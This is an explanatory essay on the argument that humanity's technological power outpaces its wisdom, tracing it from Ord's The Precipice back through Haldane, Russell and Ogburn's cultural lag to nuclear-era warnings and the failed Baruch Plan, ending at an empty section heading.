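# The wisdom gap: the argument that humanity's understanding lags its technological power

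## The argument and its premises

People who accept the wisdom gap argument believe that technology may endanger human civilization because humanity's power to do harm has grown faster than its ability to handle that power, and that the danger grows with the gap. In *The Precipice*, a widely read recent statement of the argument, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) wrote that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He called the situation "unsustainable" and expected that within the next few centuries humanity would either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future.

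"Power" here means what humanity can do with its technology, especially how much harm it can cause. "Wisdom" means civilizational wisdom, a society's capacity to choose good aims, foresee consequences, coordinate and restrain itself. The wisdom gap is how far a society's wisdom falls short of what its power requires. States with thermonuclear weapons need much more wisdom to avoid wiping out humanity than farmers with bronze axes do.

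Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000. If that million years were a single eighty-year life, humanity would be sixteen, just old enough to get into serious trouble. On the same scale, a four-year election cycle lasts a few hours, and Ord thinks humanity looks roughly that far ahead.

### The danger in question

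Ord's subject is existential risk: the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential in some other way. That loss could come from a worldwide collapse from which nobody could ever rebuild. It could also come from a permanent dystopia, such as a totalitarian regime that lasts just long enough to develop the surveillance technology it needs to last even longer, though Ord isn't sure that such a regime is possible. Even a terrible new dark age would not qualify if humanity eventually recovered. A full-scale nuclear war might not qualify either, and Ord warns against treating the chance of such a war as the chance of the end of humanity.

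Most of these risks are anthropogenic, meaning they come from human activity: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and advanced AI. The natural ones include asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics that nobody engineered. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, a talk for the website Edge, Ord (2020) pointed out that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of natural risks, which suggests that these risks are small. If the natural risk had been even 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. Nuclear weapons have existed for only eight decades, so humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence about the risk they pose.

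The distinction between natural and human-caused risks matters because the argument works only for risks that people create. Humanity most needs more power to protect itself from an asteroid, and Ord says explicitly that without technology, the accumulated risk of natural disasters would eventually doom the species. If natural risks dominated, faster technological progress might be the safest course even for a foolish civilization. But Ord judges that human-caused risks are greater than all the natural ones combined.

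Existential risks also rule out trial and error, which is how societies usually become wiser. After most catastrophes, the survivors can work out what went wrong and build something sturdier. Nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe, so people have to rely on foresight more heavily than they usually do with other risks.

### Six steps

Written out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

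1. Humanity's destructive power is growing fast.
2. Civilizational wisdom is growing more slowly, if it is growing at all.
3. A civilization's safety depends on its wisdom relative to its power.
4. So the risk of catastrophe is rising, and the situation cannot last.
5. People can change the relative speeds at which power and wisdom grow.
6. So people should advance wisdom first, ahead of further dangerous power.

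Ord supports the first step by pointing to a long acceleration through the agricultural, scientific and industrial revolutions, and then to the jump that came with nuclear weapons. One bomb at Hiroshima did as much damage as thousands of ordinary ones, and within a few years a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. Few critics would dispute that technological power has grown. The second step is much harder to establish, and in his opening pages Ord asserts it more than he demonstrates it.

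The argument depends heavily on its third step. The British policy scholar Geoff Mulgan and the social entrepreneur Rufus Pollock give the intuition behind it in *Bridging the Wisdom Gap* (2020), which compares modern people to five-year-olds who have suddenly got hold of machine guns. The danger comes from combining a powerful weapon with a user too immature to handle it. But the comparison assumes that more wisdom would reliably make people safer, which may not be true for some technologies. If a weapon ever let any one person kill millions, raising the average level of wisdom would help rather little, since a single unwise person could still use it.

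Step 4 contains two claims, and the second does not depend on the first. Ord's rough guess for existential risk this century is one in six. If the risk stopped rising and stayed at that level, humanity's chance of getting through ten centuries would be about 16 percent, so even a steady risk of that size is unsustainable. Ord therefore expects the dangerous period to be short, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. He thinks humanity will probably make it through, and says that extinction is neither inevitable nor even the most likely outcome of scientific progress.

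Ord argues for the fifth step on the grounds that human action causes the greatest risks, so human action can address them. This does not quite follow, because people can together cause something that none of them can stop alone. Ord himself notes that the First World War began without any side wanting it. His book offers better support from history. He credits past moral gains, such as the recognition of the rights of women and of minorities, to the work of reformers and activists, and says that these gains did not simply follow from prosperity. If that is right, effort can speed up at least one part of wisdom.

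Even so, step 6 does not follow from step 5 alone. A society could also narrow the gap by slowing its technology down, and someone who accepts the first five steps might well prefer that. Ord blames "a lack of wisdom" more than an excess of technology, partly because he thinks humanity needs technology to reach its potential at all. He adds that wisdom takes a long time to acquire and that after an extinction it would be too late to begin, so the work has to start before any particular threat arrives. There is a separate dispute over which kinds of understanding to speed up, and whether anyone can do so without speeding up the dangerous kinds too.

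### Three things that may lag

Ord says humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight". These are different deficiencies, and using one word for all of them causes much confusion. A lag can be moral (in what people care about), strategic (in what they understand and foresee), or institutional (in what they can do together once they know and care).

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to understand that war was close and badly wanted to avoid it, but he could not make his own side act accordingly. As Ord tells it, a Soviet general shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba against Khrushchev's explicit orders. President Kennedy then warned in secret that the United States would attack if another plane was shot down. Cuban gunners, over whom Khrushchev had even less control, were eager to hit one. Khrushchev had also forbidden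 his forces in Cuba to use their tactical nuclear weapons without his permission, and had come to fear that they would disobey that order too. So he raced to announce the withdrawal of the missiles before the next morning's reconnaissance flights.

By the Saturday, Moscow largely had the moral and strategic understanding it needed, so more moral reflection or a better theory of nuclear war would have done little to help that weekend. It lacked control over a few commanders and a means of reaching them. One Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had already begun. The example is imperfect, since the same government had earlier shown little foresight in shipping the missiles to Cuba and in at first leaving the decision to fire the tactical weapons to the local commander.

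The worst American failing was strategic. Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack on Cuba with conventional weapons. They did not know that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons on the island to destroy an invasion fleet before it could land. Better coordination in Washington would have made an attack more efficient without correcting this mistake.

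Ord's remarks on the environment illustrate a mainly moral lag better than the missile crisis does. He says that until the 1960s most people did not regard environmental destruction as an ethical issue. A society with that attitude might have excellent scientists and a capable government and still do nothing about the destruction, because too few people care.

The division affects steps 2 and 6. Moral concern might be keeping up with technology while institutions fall behind. "Wisdom lags" would then be true of institutions but not of moral concern, and money spent on moral philosophy would go to the wrong place. Mulgan and Pollock avoid a strict definition of wisdom, but they expect it to include both making good choices and being able to act on them. On that reading, Khrushchev's government was short of wisdom even while he was choosing well.

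### Levels and growth rates

People who argue about the wisdom gap easily switch between two claims. The first is that a society has less wisdom at a given moment than its power requires, which is a gap in levels, and the second is that its power is growing faster than its wisdom, which is a difference in growth rates.

Suppose a society's wisdom is scored by how much power it can safely handle, so that a score of 8 means it is safe with up to 8 units of power.

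| Year | Power | Wisdom | Gap | Wisdom as a share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 100 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 200 | 50 | 24 | 26 | 48% |
| 300 | 55 | 44 | 11 | 80% |

In the first century, wisdom doubles but power quadruples, so the gap becomes twelve times as wide. In the second, wisdom grows by 50 percent and power by only 25 percent, but the gap still widens slightly because 25 percent of power is a larger amount than 50 percent of wisdom. The gap doesn't shrink until the third century, and even then the society holds more power than it can safely handle.

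Moral progress does not by itself refute step 2, because the argument requires only that wisdom grow more slowly than power. Ord reports a good deal of progress, including a widening circle of people with recognised rights, a marked turn away from violence as an acceptable part of society, and, over the last sixty years, concern for the environment and for animals. He calls these "substantial improvements in our moral thinking", which is in tension with "if at all" but consistent with slower growth. In a note to their chart of the gap, Mulgan and Pollock likewise say that they drew wisdom as rising, but more slowly than the complexity of society, and add that it might be falling, in which case the gap would be growing even faster. A long list of present-day follies does not establish step 2 either, since a very foolish society's wisdom may still be growing faster than its power.

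The last row of the table exposes an ambiguity in step 3. Wisdom is back to 80 percent of power, as in year 0, but the gap is more than five times as wide. This society is as safe as it was in year 0 if safety depends on the ratio of wisdom to power, but not if it depends on the difference. Ord's wording doesn't settle which he means. In one place he ties rising risk to a growing gap between power and wisdom, and in another to growth in power outstripping growth in wisdom, and these descriptions give different results for the second century in the table. Nobody has a unit of measurement that would settle the question. For most of human history the answer wouldn't have mattered, because power was so low that even a society whose wisdom never improved could not have ended the species if it tried.

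### Who uses the phrase

Ord writes of a gap between power and wisdom. Mulgan and Pollock's 2020 paper, a short proposal for a research programme on how people and societies become wiser, has "wisdom gap" in its title. Their version is broader than Ord's. It puts social complexity alongside technological power on one side of the gap, and its symptoms include inequality, poor mental health, and unwise choices about food and investments, as well as climate catastrophe and runaway AI. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, an entry on the website that hosts the proposal, defines the term more plainly as a large and growing gap between technological capabilities and the capacity to use them well. A glossary from Second Renaissance also links the gap to existential risk, which brings the phrase close to Ord's meaning.

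The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit organisation known for its criticism of social media, uses the term "wisdom gap" differently. Its *What Is Humane Technology?* (2022) defines the gap as the difference between the complexity of the world and people's ability to make sense of it and respond adequately. This definition does not include the power to destroy. In the Center's account, technology also affects both sides of the gap. Synthetic media make the truth harder to find, and persuasive technology draws people into narrow and polarizing stories that make them less able to find it. In Ord's statement, technology increases power and wisdom fails to keep up. If the Center is right, some technologies also reduce wisdom, which is a stronger claim than step 2 and needs its own evidence.

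Others make the claim without the label. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied it to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. Amodei is more cautious than Ord, because he leaves open whether humanity is mature enough. He took the image of a technological adolescence from the film of *Contact*, a novel by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord also credits Sagan, for the idea that humanity became powerful faster than it became wise. Ord dates the underlying worry about human survival further back, to around 1900, when H. G. Wells lectured on the ways humanity might fail.

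## Haldane, Russell and Ogburn before the atomic bomb

By 1924, two decades before Hiroshima, three writers had set out most of the main positions people still take on the wisdom gap. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane argued that dangerous technology would force people to become more moral. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied that it would mostly strengthen whoever already held power. The American sociologist William F. Ogburn tried to measure, in years, how far laws and customs trail behind machines. None of them wrote mainly about extinction, though Haldane touched on it.

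### Haldane on danger as a spur to moral progress

*Daedalus* (Haldane, 1924), first read to a Cambridge society in February 1923, begins with two of Haldane's memories. One is of a battle in 1915 in which the shell-bursts looked like the protagonists and the soldiers like their servants. The other is of a new star he watched from a dance in India. He suggested that its light might have come from an inhabited world where an experiment with radioactivity had been too successful. He then asked whether anyone could stop scientific research. He thought a universal protest still could, but he did not expect one, because capitalists wanted the products of research and rival nations would not give up the advantages it brought them, even if wars largely ceased.

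Haldane anticipated the objection that only a being who had learned self-control should have such powers, and that "man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches". He answered that people learn self-control from having the powers. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, but people ignored them as long as there was any alternative. Then science made war so destructive that governments set up the League of Nations, the international body that began work in 1920 to keep the peace. Haldane credited this to the chemists Black and Kekulé and the flight pioneer Langley, not to the idealists.

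He thought this was a general tendency. Applied science would "magnify injustices until they become too intolerable to be borne", and then the average man, whom no prophet or poet could move, would put an end to them. He expected something similar in industry. As industries came to depend on each other, a stoppage in one would paralyse a dozen more, so owners would begin to prefer steady production to maximum profit. They might even hand some key industries over to the workers to avoid strikes. In this case the people who profit from the injustice would end it themselves, because it had become too expensive.

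If Haldane was right, more power causes more wisdom, after a delay and a good deal of suffering. Slowing technology down to let morality catch up might therefore slow morality down too.

Haldane thought it might take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority to world government. He argued that the most rabid nationalists had stayed well behind the front line in the last war, but that nobody would be behind it in the next one. He admitted a fair chance that such a war would make it impossible to organise the whole planet. Humanity would then probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity, which he said was a negligible period to a student of geology.

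Haldane's argument is weakest here as a reply to Ord, because his worst case leaves survivors who can try again, which an existential catastrophe would not. The threat alone might sometimes be enough to make governments act. But in Haldane's example millions died before they did, and the League that governments created did not prevent a second world war sixteen years after his talk.

Haldane said nobody could tell whether humanity would survive its new powers, and that the prospect was hopeful only if mankind could "adjust its morality to its powers". He meant changing traditional morals rather than obeying them more strictly, because he thought a change in the scale of human power could turn good actions into bad ones. Patriotism had been a virtue when armies were weak, but better armaments had made it a menace to the world. Resignation in the face of an epidemic had been a religious virtue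 until people understood hygiene. A society could therefore become less fit to handle its technology even if its morals stayed the same.

### Russell on who controls science

Russell (1924) titled his reply to Haldane *Icarus*, after the son of Daedalus, who learned to fly from his father and died through his own rashness. He wrote that he liked Haldane's picture of the future, but that long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical. He feared that rulers would use science to strengthen dominant groups rather than to make people happy.

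He argued that new technology gave leaders more control over their followers, even in countries that were becoming formally more democratic. Governors in ancient empires decided almost everything for themselves because orders from the capital took so long to arrive. The telegraph and telephone let a central government give orders at once, and the railway let it send troops if anyone disobeyed. Modern printing made one newspaper with a large circulation much cheaper than many small ones, so opinion became more uniform and easier to steer.

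This is a serious problem for Haldane, because people can end an intolerable injustice only if they know what is causing it and are strong enough to remove it. A government that influences the newspapers can mislead them about the cause, and one with troops and railways can defeat them if they discover it anyway. Russell expected the psychologists then advising American advertisers to become very useful in persuading voters that their governments were wise and good.

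Russell was no more hopeful about technologies meant to improve people. Haldane had imagined a future society that chose its most gifted members as the parents of the next generation. Russell pointed out that reformers always imagine people like themselves running the reform, when in practice it passes to the average official. Officials would select the kinds of people they like, and prime ministers and bishops might father half the next generation. If physiologists learned to control emotions, an oligarchy could give its own children a disposition to command and workers' children a disposition to obey. Such technology would outrun wisdom and also reduce ordinary people's ability to object, much as the Center for Humane Technology now says persuasive media does.

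Russell thought that science helps the holders of power achieve their purposes, so whether it does good or harm depends on what those purposes are. He judged that in his own time they were mainly bad, and that science had not given people any more self-control or kindliness with which to improve them.

Russell also thought the bad purposes arose because human instincts of power and rivalry no longer suited human circumstances, so people fought too much. He compared this to overeating in domestic dogs. Their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger because food was hard to find, and dogs still have it when food is plentiful. Later writers call this evolutionary mismatch. Russell thought rivalry was stronger than greed among energetic and well-to-do people. Two football teams would score far more goals if they joined forces and scored at each end in turn, but nobody suggests it, because the players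 want to win. He thought big businesses behaved the same way, and that nations had taken up the businesses' quarrels.

### The love-philtre and the bootstrapping problem

Near the end of *Icarus*, Russell may have given the first clear statement of the bootstrapping problem, which is that people already need some wisdom to want, build and rightly use a means of becoming wiser. He wrote about kindliness, which is only one part of civilizational wisdom, but the same reasoning applies to the other parts.

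Russell imagined that kindly impulses depended on the glands and that physiologists had found a substance to strengthen them. An international secret society of physiologists could then kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with it. The French leader Poincaré would wish the miners of the Ruhr well, and Lord Curzon would feel the same about Indian nationalists. But the physiologists would have no reason to do this unless they were already benevolent, so they would first have to take the "love-philtre" themselves. Without it, they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Russell concluded that "only kindliness can save the world", and that people who knew how to produce it would not do so unless they were already kindly.

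Russell considered whether self-interest could lead people to act kindly. He recalled reading, though he had forgotten where, about early Quaker shopkeepers who refused to haggle because they thought it dishonest to ask for more than they would accept. Customers found fixed prices so convenient that the shopkeepers grew rich. A merely shrewd person could have adopted the same policy, but Russell says nobody was shrewd enough. In his view, people who want to injure others persuade themselves that doing so is in their interest, so they miss opportunities to profit from kindness.

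The example does not prove that escape is impossible. Russell writes as though the physiologists have either enough kindliness or none, but a little might be enough to make someone take a small dose, which would make a larger one more attractive. In his story, a small group of kind people would also be enough to start with, provided they gained control of the substance before the army did. This makes the problem less hopeless than Russell suggests, but also more political.

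Russell's remedy for war was a world government. He thought scientific civilization needed one and that, because of human folly, only force would establish it. He argued that new inventions kept raising the most efficient size for an organisation, and that this size would soon be the whole planet. Two rival groups might then fight for mastery, and the winner, perhaps the United States, could impose a single order. It would be cruel at first, but after half a dozen failed revolts the losers would give up hope, the rulers would feel secure and relax, and real democracy might eventually follow.

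Russell himself had given a good reason to doubt that the tyranny would relax. Rulers who could make their subjects obedient by injection would have no need to relax it, and it could become the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Russell stated a different doubt in his last sentence, where he wondered whether, given the sterility of the Roman Empire, the collapse of civilization might be preferable to a world under one group. He returned to the subject in the nuclear age with a manifesto.

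### Ogburn's cultural lag

Haldane and Russell argued from a handful of vivid examples. Ogburn had already tried to be more systematic in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines, buildings and raw materials, from the adaptive culture that people use to manage it, such as laws, customs and policies. When material culture changes, adaptive culture usually has to change too, but it often does so years later. Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag" and society's condition in the meantime "maladjustment".

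His most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. When most people worked on farms or with hand tools, accidents were fairly rare, and the common law of negligence dealt with them tolerably well by making the person at fault pay. As factories and railways spread, judges in an English case of 1837 and an American one of 1841 accepted defences that protected employers. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's carelessness.

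Workers' compensation laws replaced this with nearly automatic payments based on the injury. To find out when such laws became necessary, Ogburn estimated the number of accidents in 1870, when about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, transport and trade. He had no accident figures for that year, so he applied a rate of one death per thousand workers, derived from an estimate for 1913. This gave 3,500 deaths, along with roughly 100,000 injuries that disabled a worker for four weeks or more. He concluded that the United States had come to need compensation laws sometime between 1850 and 1870.

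Germany had a workers' compensation scheme by 1884. In the United States, Maryland passed a limited law in 1902 and Montana another in 1909, but courts struck both down, along with New York's general law of 1910. Five states had laws in force by the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century, ending around 1915. If the 1870 accident rate held throughout, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Compensation laws would not have saved all of them, but Ogburn thought they would have prevented many accidents by giving employers a financial reason to improve safety.

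Haldane could have claimed this as a success, since machines magnified an injustice and legislators eventually corrected it. But the correction took fifty years, and for much of that time the law protected the stronger party, as Russell would have expected. Legislators could have copied the German scheme, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Ogburn's explanations included legislatures that met only every two years and the fact that the whole of society had to pass a reform that one class needed. In terms of the wisdom gap, the lag was mainly institutional, with some moral indifference.

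Ogburn expected lags to pile up because material culture was changing faster and faster. He measured lag in years, and a lag of the same length leaves a wider gap when technology advances faster. Suppose that institutions always run 50 years behind technology. If technological power doubles every 25 years, they are suited to a quarter of the power society has. If it doubles every 10 years, they are suited to one thirty-second of it.

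### Whether "lag" is a value judgment

People may disagree about whether a society is maladjusted. An American factory owner in 1890, for example, may have thought the law of negligence suited industrial conditions very well. In *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations in the United States, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1944) listed "maladjustment" and "cultural lag" among terms that carry unstated value judgments. He observed that calling something a lag presumes that people ought to eliminate it.

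When Myrdal raised the problem with social scientists, they granted that such terms can imply approval or disapproval, but said the values implied were sometimes so general as to be self-evident, such as cooperation and social order. Myrdal answered that scientists should state even these values openly. He added that such values are not self-evident to everyone, since a group with a bad bargain may prefer continued conflict to an orderly settlement.

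This objection is fairly weak against Ogburn's accident case. He gave his reasons for preferring compensation laws: they reached more of the injured, paid them sooner, and put part of the cost on industry, which he thought fair. Readers can therefore see his standards, even if they reject them. He also conceded that many other alleged lags were matters of argument and opinion, and that a proposal for reform does not prove that a lag exists. The wisdom gap argument relies on an even less controversial standard, because hardly anyone disputes that human extinction would be bad. The objection is stronger when someone uses "wisdom" to mean the policies they already favour.

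A related complaint, made by Heather Osborne in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, is that the theory is unmeasurable and unfalsifiable. She also finds in it an assumption that change means progress. "Unmeasurable" is too strong for the accident case, although Ogburn could date the start of that lag only to within twenty years. Unfalsifiability is harder to answer. Ogburn himself noticed that an old arrangement will appear to lag as soon as anybody thinks of a better one. Brinkman and Brinkman, who defend the theory, say that it helps to explain social problems and anticipate new ones. That may be true, but it doesn't tell anyone what evidence would count against the theory. The thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* says the theory was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides.

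### Whether technology is the driver

Critics also objected that in Ogburn's account technology changes first and everything else follows. Adam Briggle and Carl Mitcham point out in *Cultural Lag* that culture can lead too. Max Weber, Lynn White and other historians of the rise of modern science and technology in Europe argued that cultural change came first. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in *Social Change*, a review of Ogburn's book, found the treatment of lag brilliant and convincing. But he objected, more basically, that only individuals cause social change, and that laws of culture which leave out individual behaviour merely describe social change.

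Ogburn had anticipated part of this. He denied that technology always changes first, and gave the example of religious taboos that alter what people eat. In later work he cited the early years of Buddhism in India as a period when religion drove other changes. He claimed that in modern societies most changes begin with technology, because inventions accumulate and people adopt them for comfort, speed or wealth without waiting for a new moral code. A few counterexamples do not refute a claim about frequency. Allport's point is harder to dismiss, because "the law lagged" does not identify which judges, employers or legislators would have had to act differently, and a would-be reformer needs to know that.

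Myrdal thought that Ogburn's view led to the fatalistic conclusion that powerful social trends made deliberate efforts to change the world futile. The 1935 passage that Myrdal quoted as evidence does not go that far. In it, Ogburn wrote that better communications might slightly speed up institutional change, though he expected grave social disturbances anyway. In his 1922 book, Ogburn had also given reformers the task of making adjustments faster.

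Briggle and Mitcham, drawing on the writer Alvin Toffler, note that a society can respond to a lag by slowing or redirecting the technology as well as by adjusting faster, and that the choice depends on what sort of society people want. Ogburn thought it conceivable that people could prepare an adaptation before the material change arrived, as they would need to if the change carried a risk of extinction. He added that this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

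## Nuclear-era warnings and what they said was lagging

Few people could prepare for the atomic bomb, because its makers kept it secret until the United States dropped it. Between 1946 and 1964, a physicist, a general, a mathematician, two philosophers and a Baptist minister warned that something had fallen dangerously far behind the new weapons, but they disagreed about what it was and therefore about what to do.

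### Understanding and conscience

On 24 May 1946, Albert Einstein telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans that "the unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking", a line that became famous. In the telegram, which Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* quotes at length, he asked for $200,000 to teach the public that mankind needed "a new type of thinking" to survive.

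In another appeal the next January, Einstein (1947) made clearer that the thinking he wanted people to give up was the "outmoded concept of narrow nationalisms". He also wanted a world government with power over all military matters, as Time reported in *Einstein on Politics*. He sought international control through education, because he believed citizens who understood the bomb would insist on it.

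Public understanding did have some effect. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the first attempts to govern nuclear weapons, count growing fear of atomic war among the reasons Washington took radical plans seriously in 1946. But the public was also easily alarmed about secrecy and security, which made it an unreliable supporter of sharing anything with Moscow. Even a well-informed American public also had no power to remove Stalin from office.

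General Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, thought people had plenty of knowledge and too little conscience. In his *Armistice Day Address* (1948), he told the Boston Chamber of Commerce that the world had achieved "brilliance without wisdom, power without conscience" and called it a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". If he was right, teaching people more about the bomb would do little good.

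Bradley's remedy was more ordinary than his diagnosis. He asked Americans to practise democracy and good citizenship at home, stay strong enough to deter an attack, and keep seeking agreement with a nation that he blamed for most of the tension. The Spectator (1948), a British magazine, quoted the speech and asked "But then what?" If the answer was democracy or Christianity, it argued, somebody had to convert the totalitarians, and nobody had explained how. This is a good objection, because Bradley had accused all of mankind of moral infancy but proposed remedies mostly for his own side.

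In his Nobel lecture, *The quest for peace and justice*, Martin Luther King (1964) said that humanity suffered from a moral and spiritual "lag", and that greater material power brought greater peril without "proportionate growth of the soul". Taken literally, "proportionate" means that safety depends on the ratio of wisdom to power, which Ord's wording leaves open. King saw the lag in racial injustice and poverty as well as in war. He said that people already had the resources and know-how to end poverty and lacked only the will, which makes that lag almost purely moral.

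His method was nonviolent resistance, and he could point to results. Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act a few months earlier, and he reported that most communities in the American South were obeying it. He proposed that governments study nonviolence and try it in their relations with each other. American protesters, however, could appeal to a Supreme Court and a Congress with authority over the segregationists. No court or legislature had such authority over both the United States and the Soviet Union, so a change of heart might not have been enough.

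### Loyalty and imagination

By the 1950s, Russell, who in *Icarus* had expected force to unite the world, wanted a statement that scientists on both sides of the Cold War could sign. Einstein signed the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* in his last days, and Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatories. The manifesto described the old way of thinking more exactly, saying that people were still asking how their own group could win a war when they needed to ask how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for everyone.

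Russell and Einstein thought people failed to grasp the danger of nuclear war partly because the word "mankind" "feels vague and abstract". People scarcely imagined that they and their grandchildren were in danger, so they hoped governments could ban the new weapons without giving up war. Russell and Einstein called this hope illusory. Once a war began, both sides would make hydrogen bombs, whatever they had promised, because a side that made none would lose. The two men welcomed a ban as a first step, since it would reduce tension, but concluded that governments had to give up war, and with it some of their sovereignty.

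The philosopher Günther Anders, a German-Jewish refugee who had settled in Vienna, made the failure of imagination his main subject. His 1956 book appeared in English only in 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Its central idea, as Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, is the "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. Anders found similar gaps between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience. A bomber crew can kill hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody can mourn that many as they would mourn a friend.

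In a 1957 essay quoted on the website Aphelis, Anders wrote that the people who control the bomb are as incompetent as everyone else, through no fault of their own. Replacing them would therefore not help. Nor would more facts, because someone can know the casualty estimates for a nuclear war without taking them in. Blumenfeld's essay *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) describes Anders's remedy as stretching the imagination until it catches up. This included learning to feel as much fear as the danger deserved, and frightening one's neighbours too.

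Dawsey objects that describing the gap as common to all people hides the conflict between workers and owners, and leaves it unclear who would resist the machines. Allport had a similar complaint about Ogburn. It is also doubtful that people need to feel a danger in proportion to its size before they can act on it. An insurer, for example, can price flood cover sensibly even if none of its staff fear floods.

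More fear could make things worse. Russell and Einstein wanted to reduce each side's fear of a surprise attack. Anders wanted people to fear the bomb rather than the enemy, but a frightened public may not distinguish between the two.

### Political forms on a small planet

The mathematician John von Neumann had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His essay for *Fortune* magazine, *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), attributed the crisis to the earth's limited size rather than to anyone's morals or errors.

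He argued that people had mostly used faster machines to do bigger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human habits and reaction times stay roughly the same. Armies, businesses and governments therefore spread over larger areas. From the mid-eighteenth century until the early twentieth there was always more room, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955 these operations were nearly as large as the planet, which he called "undersized and underorganized". He thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

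John von Neumann rejected banning dangerous technologies in the later pages of his essay, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018). Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that he expected any attempt to separate them to fail within about ten years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if governments had already solved their main problem. He preferred to eliminate war, but doubted that the wish for peace would last as memories of 1945 faded. He was left with "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political forms, which he did not try to design.

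Von Neumann found hope in the fact that humanity had come through similar tests before, and concluded that the only qualities one could specify in advance were "patience, flexibility, intelligence". This hope is hard to reconcile with his argument earlier in the essay that humanity could no longer come through by spreading out, as it had in the past.

Some of these remedies cannot be combined. Einstein thought small steps were worse than useless, because the United States would keep the bomb secret while it took them, without convincing anyone else of its reasons. Von Neumann disagreed, since he thought small steps were the only remedy available. A government that agreed with Einstein would rely entirely on one sweeping agreement, and in 1946 the United States proposed something close to that.

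### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and the public administrator David Lilienthal completed a plan for international control, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main author. The committee assumed that inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly making bombs. Under the plan, a United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no country could seize them all if the system collapsed. It would also do advanced research, because the committee thought an agency that only enforced rules would not recognise new threats (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

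President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. The committee had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. Baruch added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, with the United States giving up its bombs only at the end.

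On 14 June Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) calls dramatic and prophetic. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. In the final vote in December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

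Some American decisions were certainly foolish. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives liked him, and that Baruch picked friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which critics at the time recognised as almost worthless, since other countries could go to war against a country that cheated whatever the Security Council decided. Most American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for many years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

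But Zaidi and Dafoe judge that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because several other obstacles were each serious enough to stop it. After Hiroshima, Stalin was determined to have a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs to deter a Soviet army they could not match in Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets to it, should it ever decide to destroy the Soviet programme. Even two far-sighted leaders who both preferred a world without atomic bombs would have struggled with this last problem, because each would have needed protection against the other's cheating before the agreement could provide it.

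On the whole, conflicting interests and the lack of a safe way for the two sides to check on each other explain the plan's failure better than ignorance or bad morals do. More foresight would have helped somewhat. Zaidi and Dafoe include leaders far more worried about an arms race among the changes that might have produced a deal, along with equal military strength and a Soviet Union content with junior status. If wisdom includes the ability to coordinate, then the plan failed through lack of wisdom by definition, which doesn't explain which ability was missing.

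Technology later gave governments part of what they had lacked. Satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling let them monitor each other's nuclear activities from a distance, and Summerscales credits these tools with breaking the long deadlock over inspections. This complicates the case for slowing technology in general until institutions catch up, because the institutions' progress depended partly on new technology.

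### What the manifesto produced

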